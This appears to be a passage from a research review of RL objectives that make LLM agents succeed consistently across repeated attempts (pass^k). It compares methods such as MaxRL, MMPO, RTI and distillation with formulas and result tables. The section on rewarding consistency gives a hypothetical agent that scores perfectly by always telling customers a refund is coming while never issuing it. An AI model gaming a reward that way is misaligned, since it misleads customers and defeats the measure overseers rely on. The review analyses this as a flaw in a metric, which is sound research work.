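In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) report the numbers needed to check this, although not pass^k itself. They trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on objectives from pass@1 to pass@8 and measured pass@k for several values of k. For a task with success rate p, pass@2 is 2p − p² and pass^2 is p², so the two add up to 2p. Averaged over tasks, pass^2 is therefore twice the success rate minus pass@2. The last two columns are calculated this way, and all figures are percentages.

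| Model and test | Average success: trained on pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16: trained on pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^2: trained on pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 | 19.1 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 | 50.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma 2, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 | 33.4 | 27.1 |

Average success fell by about 2 points in each case, while pass^2 fell by between 4.5 and 6.5 points. So the objective affects consistency, as the reward explanation predicts. The opposite change might not help as much, since a model may lose consistency more easily than it gains it.

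The same experiments are some evidence against the idea that preserving entropy makes models more reliable. On mathematics, a baseline trained with an entropy bonus had a pass^2 of 15.7% for Gemma and 45.1% for Llama, well below the scores from training on pass@1. A crude bonus may work differently from KL-Cov, but more variety in itself did not help.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* describes a way to get the effect of pass@k training without comparing k attempts. The trainer samples the starting model once to estimate its success rate on each task, then calculates the success rate p* that the best policy would reach. It multiplies that task's reward by k(1 − p*)^(k−1). For k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 if p* is 0.1 and only 0.004 if p* is 0.9. In tests on the 2026 AIME, models trained with k above 1 usually gained less in average success than models trained the ordinary way,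 but overtook them when given more attempts. The choice of k can therefore favor either solving tasks more often or solving more of them.

### Milder ways to favour hard tasks

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. The logarithm can be written as a sum over failures,

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

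where (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. The method, MaxRL, therefore optimizes a mixture of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with less weight on each later term. In practice, it changes one line of GRPO by dividing r − μ by the mean reward μ instead of the standard deviation. With two successes in a group of eight, each success gets an advantage of +3 and each failure −1. With six successes, each success gets only +0.33 and each failure still gets −1.

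In one experiment's comparison runs, an ordinary outcome reward nearly closed the gap between average success and pass^k. A very small model learned to find its way through mazes, with a million different mazes for practice. After 9,000 updates with GRPO or RLOO, its pass@k was almost equal to its average success. That can happen only if the model solves nearly every maze either always or never, so pass^k must have been almost equal to average success too.

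The paper treats this as a fault, because a model that never solves a maze has nothing left to learn from. MaxRL kept a wide gap between pass@k and average success, yet it solved more mazes than the most consistent model at every number of attempts tested. The result supports the sceptics, who expect enough training to close the gap, but it also looks like behaviour narrowing around both right and wrong answers. Mazes are a favourable case because they have no customers or domain rules.

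When a small model was trained repeatedly on the same school mathematics problems, average success under GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving after 50. Unfinished learning can't be the full explanation if more training on the same data stops helping.

Zhang and colleagues propose another compromise, Multi-Moment Policy Optimization (MMPO). It minimizes the sum of the chances that one attempt fails, that two attempts both fail, and so on, up to all T attempts failing. This is the same as minimizing the expected number of attempts until the first success, with the count capped at T + 1.

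Zhang and colleagues prove that, at equal average success, the MMPO objective favours a model whose success rates are spread evenly across tasks. Pass^k instead favours uneven rates. Suppose one model has success rates of 90% and 50% on two tasks, and another has 70% on both. MMPO rates the even model as better, but its average pass^8 is 6%, against 22% for the uneven one.

Their results showed little sign of the conflict. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.0% on five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO and 47.6% after MMPO, while pass@16 rose from 62.2% to 66.2%. Average success was 72% of pass@16 in both cases, so the model solved more problems without any obvious loss of consistency. Their version of pass@k training, with k = 3, also raised the average slightly, to 45.9%. The loss of average success that Walder and Karkhanis measured therefore isn't inevitable, at least with small k, though these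 differences between training runs are small.

### A reward for succeeding every time

A trainer could reward an agent only when all k attempts succeed, whereas pass@k training rewards it when any one does. The simplest version gives every rollout in a group a reward of 1 if they all succeed and 0 otherwise. GRPO can't use this reward, because rollouts in the same group would always get the same reward and every advantage would be zero. A trainer could compare whole groups with one another instead, but successes would be too rare on hard tasks. With eight rollouts per group, all eight succeed in one of every 390,625 groups on average at a 20% success rate, and in one of every 256 at 50%.

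A better version samples n rollouts and considers every subset of size k, as Walder and Karkhanis do for pass@k. Pass^k is one minus the chance of at least one failure, so swapping success and failure in their formula and reversing the sign gives the reward for pass^k. If c of the n rollouts succeed, each failure gets 0 and each success gets

(k / n) · C(c − 1, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1).

The fraction of binomial coefficients is the share of sets of k − 1 other rollouts in which every rollout succeeds. It is zero unless at least k rollouts in the group succeed. With n = 8, k = 4 and a success rate of 20%, only 6% of groups meet that condition, although 83% contain both successes and failures and would be useful in ordinary training.

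This reward is noisy because it doesn't compare a rollout with the others. Zhang and colleagues subtract the success rate of the other rollouts, and the same step works for pass^k. If s of the other n − 1 rollouts succeed, a rollout with reward r gets the advantage

k · [C(s, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)] · (r − s / (n − 1)).

The table applies this to groups of eight and also shows the corresponding advantages for average success and pass@4. Each cell lists the advantage of a success, then the advantage of a failure.

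| Successes in the group | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.86, −0.29 | +1.96, −0.33 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | +0.57, −0.57 | +0.26, −0.07 | +0.07, −0.26 |
| 6 | +0.29, −0.86 | 0, 0 | +0.33, −1.96 |
| 7 | +0.14, −1.00 | 0, 0 | +0.33, −4.00 |
| 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the refund agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, training on pass^4 penalises each failure more than twice as strongly as ordinary training does, but if only two attempts succeed, the agent learns nothing from pass^4 training.

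A penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the problem on hard tasks worse. The method in *Controlling Sharpening* finds the best success rate by balancing the gain from the objective against this penalty. For pass^k, the balance is

k·p^(k−1) = β · ln(odds of success / starting odds),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take k = 8 and β = 0.5. A task that starts at 50% would climb to almost 100%, whereas training on average success would leave it at 88%. But a task that starts at 20% would stay at about 20%, because the penalty outweighs the gain from any small improvement. It would have to pass about 77% before the reward could pull it the rest of the way. Average success would take the same task to 65%.

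Training for high pass^k would therefore probably have to start by optimizing average success and switch to pass^k later. Walder and Karkhanis report that changing k during training improved both average success and pass@k, so changing the objective partway through training is at least practical.

There is also a gentler objective. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the mean reward on each task with

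(1/β) · ln(mean of e^(βr)),

where β now sets the attitude to risk. Values near zero give average success, large positive values approach the best reward among the attempts, and large negative values approach the worst. With β = −4, a small gain counts about 12 times as much at a success rate of 95% as at 20%. Under pass^8, the ratio is more than 50,000. The risk-averse version would therefore emphasise nearly solved tasks without giving up on hard ones. In a group with two successes out of eight, it still gives each success +0.24 and each failure −0.08.

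Jiang and colleagues trained only with positive β because they wanted models to explore more. Pass@k training, MaxRL and MMPO also put more weight on hard tasks than average success does, so none of these experiments directly tests whether rewarding repeated success would raise pass^k. Okonkwo and colleagues came closer to testing this with their pass^k sampler, which traded coverage for consistency on easy problems, as the arithmetic predicts.

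### Rewarding consistency itself

A trainer could also reward an agent for behaving the same way each time, whether or not it succeeds. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) compare two independent attempts at the same task turn by turn. A language model scores each pair of actions 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they are contradictory and 0.5 if they are in between. The divergence is the expected sum of these scores over the rest of the conversation, with later turns counting for less. The researchers train a small neural network to predict this divergence, then use GRPO to reward the agent for keeping it low.

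Abichandani and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. An agent that always tells customers their refund is on its way, and never issues one, would get a perfect score. The researchers think training avoided this problem because it started from agents that already made some progress on the tasks.

The tests used Qwen2.5 models on τ²-bench and ToolSandbox, another tool-use benchmark, with eight attempts at each of eight tasks. On ToolSandbox, training made the 7B model behave more consistently, cutting its measured divergence from 0.67 to 0.32. But its pass^3 stayed at 28.6%, and its single-attempt success fell from 29.7% to 25.0%. On τ²-bench, the 7B model's divergence didn't change, and its pass^3 rose from 0.6% to 3.0%. Imitating successful examples raised pass^3 to 7.1%.

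These figures are too rough to settle much. Eight tasks is a small sample, and a pass^3 of 28.6% is impossible alongside a single-attempt success rate of 25.0% if both describe the same attempts. The headline measure of consistency is also flawed because it divides the standard deviation of an agent's progress by the mean, so it improves whenever the agent makes more progress with the same spread. In one τ²-bench task, the spread fell but mean progress fell by a larger proportion, so the agent appeared less consistent.

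The ToolSandbox result makes sense because two attempts can reach a correct refund by different routes, and forcing them onto the same route gains nothing.

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) has a similar-sounding purpose, but it penalises variance between the objectives within one attempt, not between attempts. Suppose an answer scores well for correctness and badly for format. Ordinary training adds or averages the two scores, so the good one can make up for the bad one. RVPO instead uses a soft minimum, which gives most weight to the lowest score.

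On tool-calling tasks, models trained with RVPO learned the required format sooner but reached about the same final accuracy as models trained with other methods. A 3B model scored 80.4%, against 80.7% with a method that averages the scores. Montero and colleagues did not measure success over repeated attempts. If RVPO affects pass^k, it does so through compliance with domain rules, since scoring compliance separately could stop a good result from hiding a violation.

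### Repairing failed rollouts

The largest improvement in pass^k came from an experiment that left the outcome reward alone and changed the rollouts. Chen and colleagues developed their method, Rollout-Time Intervention (RTI), for groups in which all eight rollouts fail and GRPO learns nothing. For such a group, the model makes one more attempt with help:

1. A validator checks each step against the evaluation criteria and flags errors likely to ruin the attempt.
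2. A corrector rewrites a flagged step, changing as little as possible.
3. A verifier rejects the correction if it relies on information the agent couldn't have had.
4. A filter discards corrections that the model itself would have been very unlikely to write.

The same model plays all three roles. If the repaired attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the failures, leaving the group with one success and seven failures. GRPO then gives the repaired attempt an advantage of +2.65. RTI also puts slightly more weight on the tokens that the correction changed most.

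The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on telecom and on Navigation, a set of 150 tasks in which the agent plans routes with real map tools. Each of the last three rows gives results with one part of the method removed. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Telecom: average | pass^4 | pass@4 | Navigation: average | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.8 | 10.5 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 24.7 | 43.3 |
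| RTI | 61.4 | 31.6 | 92.1 | 57.3 | 39.3 | 66.0 |
| No verifier | 38.6 | 14.9 | 67.5 | 26.0 | 7.3 | 38.0 |
| No filter | 54.4 | 18.4 | 79.8 | 50.0 | 24.0 | 65.3 |
| No extra token weight | 60.5 | 20.2 | 88.6 | 55.3 | 33.3 | 62.0 |

On telecom, RTI tripled pass^4 compared with GRPO without rewarding repeated success, so a low pass^4 after GRPO doesn't prove that an outcome reward can't do better. But the agent still solved 69 of the 114 tasks on some attempts and not others, compared with 67 after GRPO. It solved 36 tasks on all four attempts, compared with 12 after GRPO, and 9 on none, compared with 35. Many tasks must have moved from never solved to sometimes solved, and about as many from sometimes to always.

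On Navigation, the version without the filter had an average success rate 15 points higher than GRPO's, but a slightly lower pass^4. It solved many more tasks at least once, but did not solve them reliably.

Leaving out the extra token weight had a different effect. On telecom, average success fell by less than a point, but pass^4 fell by more than eleven points, from 36 tasks to 23. Because the average barely changed, this suggests that the training signal affects reliability directly, and that agents become more consistent when training picks out the decisive step, as the explanation about scoring only at the end predicts. However, the extra weight can change a token's influence by at most 20%, which seems small for such a large effect. On Navigation, pass^4 fell by six points and average success by two. Repeated training runs would show how much of these drops is due to chance.

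Several things besides the repaired steps could explain RTI's advantage over GRPO. The validator has access to the actions the task requires. On telecom, it also has a list of the tools only the customer can use, which addresses the mistake that limited GRPO. On retail and airline tasks, it flags any change to the database that the customer hasn't explicitly confirmed. RTI therefore supplies information about steps and domain rules that an outcome reward lacks. Its success is compatible with three of the explanations, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

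The gains were also smaller for the stronger Qwen3.5-9B on tasks it could already do. Its mean pass^k on telecom was 95.2% with RTI and 94.3% with GSPO. On retail, it was 81.1% with RTI and 73.9% with GRPO, while average success rose from 84.2% to 88.6%.

RTI helped more where Qwen3.5-9B had more to learn, and some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. Chen and colleagues trained the model on variants of 20 hard tasks from ClawEval, then tested it on 179 other tasks from the same benchmark. Mean pass^k on the test tasks was 43.6% before training, 45.9% after GRPO and 54.5% after RTI. With RTI, average success rose less than pass^k, from 54.3% to 62.9%.

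### Help from a teacher or from different practice

Chen and colleagues also compared two ways of learning from a larger model, the teacher. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the agent makes its own attempts and the teacher scores every token, so the agent gets feedback on all tasks, including those it sometimes solves. In LUFFY, the agent learns from the teacher's successful attempts only on tasks where all the agent's attempts in a group fail, so the method mainly adds solutions to tasks the agent can't solve. The table gives percentages averaged over k = 1 to 4.

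| Model and domain | Average: OPD | LUFFY | Mean pass@k: OPD | LUFFY | Mean pass^k: OPD | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, telecom | 55.3 | 49.1 | 68.6 | 72.6 | 36.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Navigation | 37.3 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 51.5 | 32.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 47.5 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 59.5 | 30.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 68.4 | 71.9 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 46.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Navigation | 70.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 | 76.2 | 58.7 | 65.2 |
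| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 79.5 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

For Qwen3-8B on telecom, Navigation and airline, LUFFY solved more tasks at least once, while OPD solved tasks more consistently. On Navigation, their average success was almost the same. These results fit the idea that feedback on single steps improves reliability. But LUFFY did better on both measures on retail, and with Qwen3.5-9B it had the higher mean pass^k on Navigation and airline. Token scores from a teacher may help most when the agent still makes many basic mistakes.

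The comparison also includes AEPO, a training method for agents that manages entropy both when it samples attempts and when it updates the model. AEPO's mean pass^k was higher than GRPO's in five of the six combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, and higher than GSPO's also in five. For Qwen3-8B on retail, AEPO and GSPO had the same average success, 63.2%, but AEPO's mean pass^k was 49.8% and GSPO's was 46.3%. These results modestly support the explanation that training narrows behaviour too early. But AEPO also changes how the trainer spreads its rollouts, so entropy may not be the reason for the higher scores.

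SENTINEL, the retail training method that penalises skipping authentication, also builds new training tasks from the agent's failures. These tasks should produce more groups that contain both successes and failures, and more practice with rules that seldom matter in ordinary tasks. A gain from this practice would fit the account of rare violations, but it would fit unfinished learning equally well, since the agent gets more training where it is weak. Comparing SENTINEL with ordinary training can't separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the penalty.
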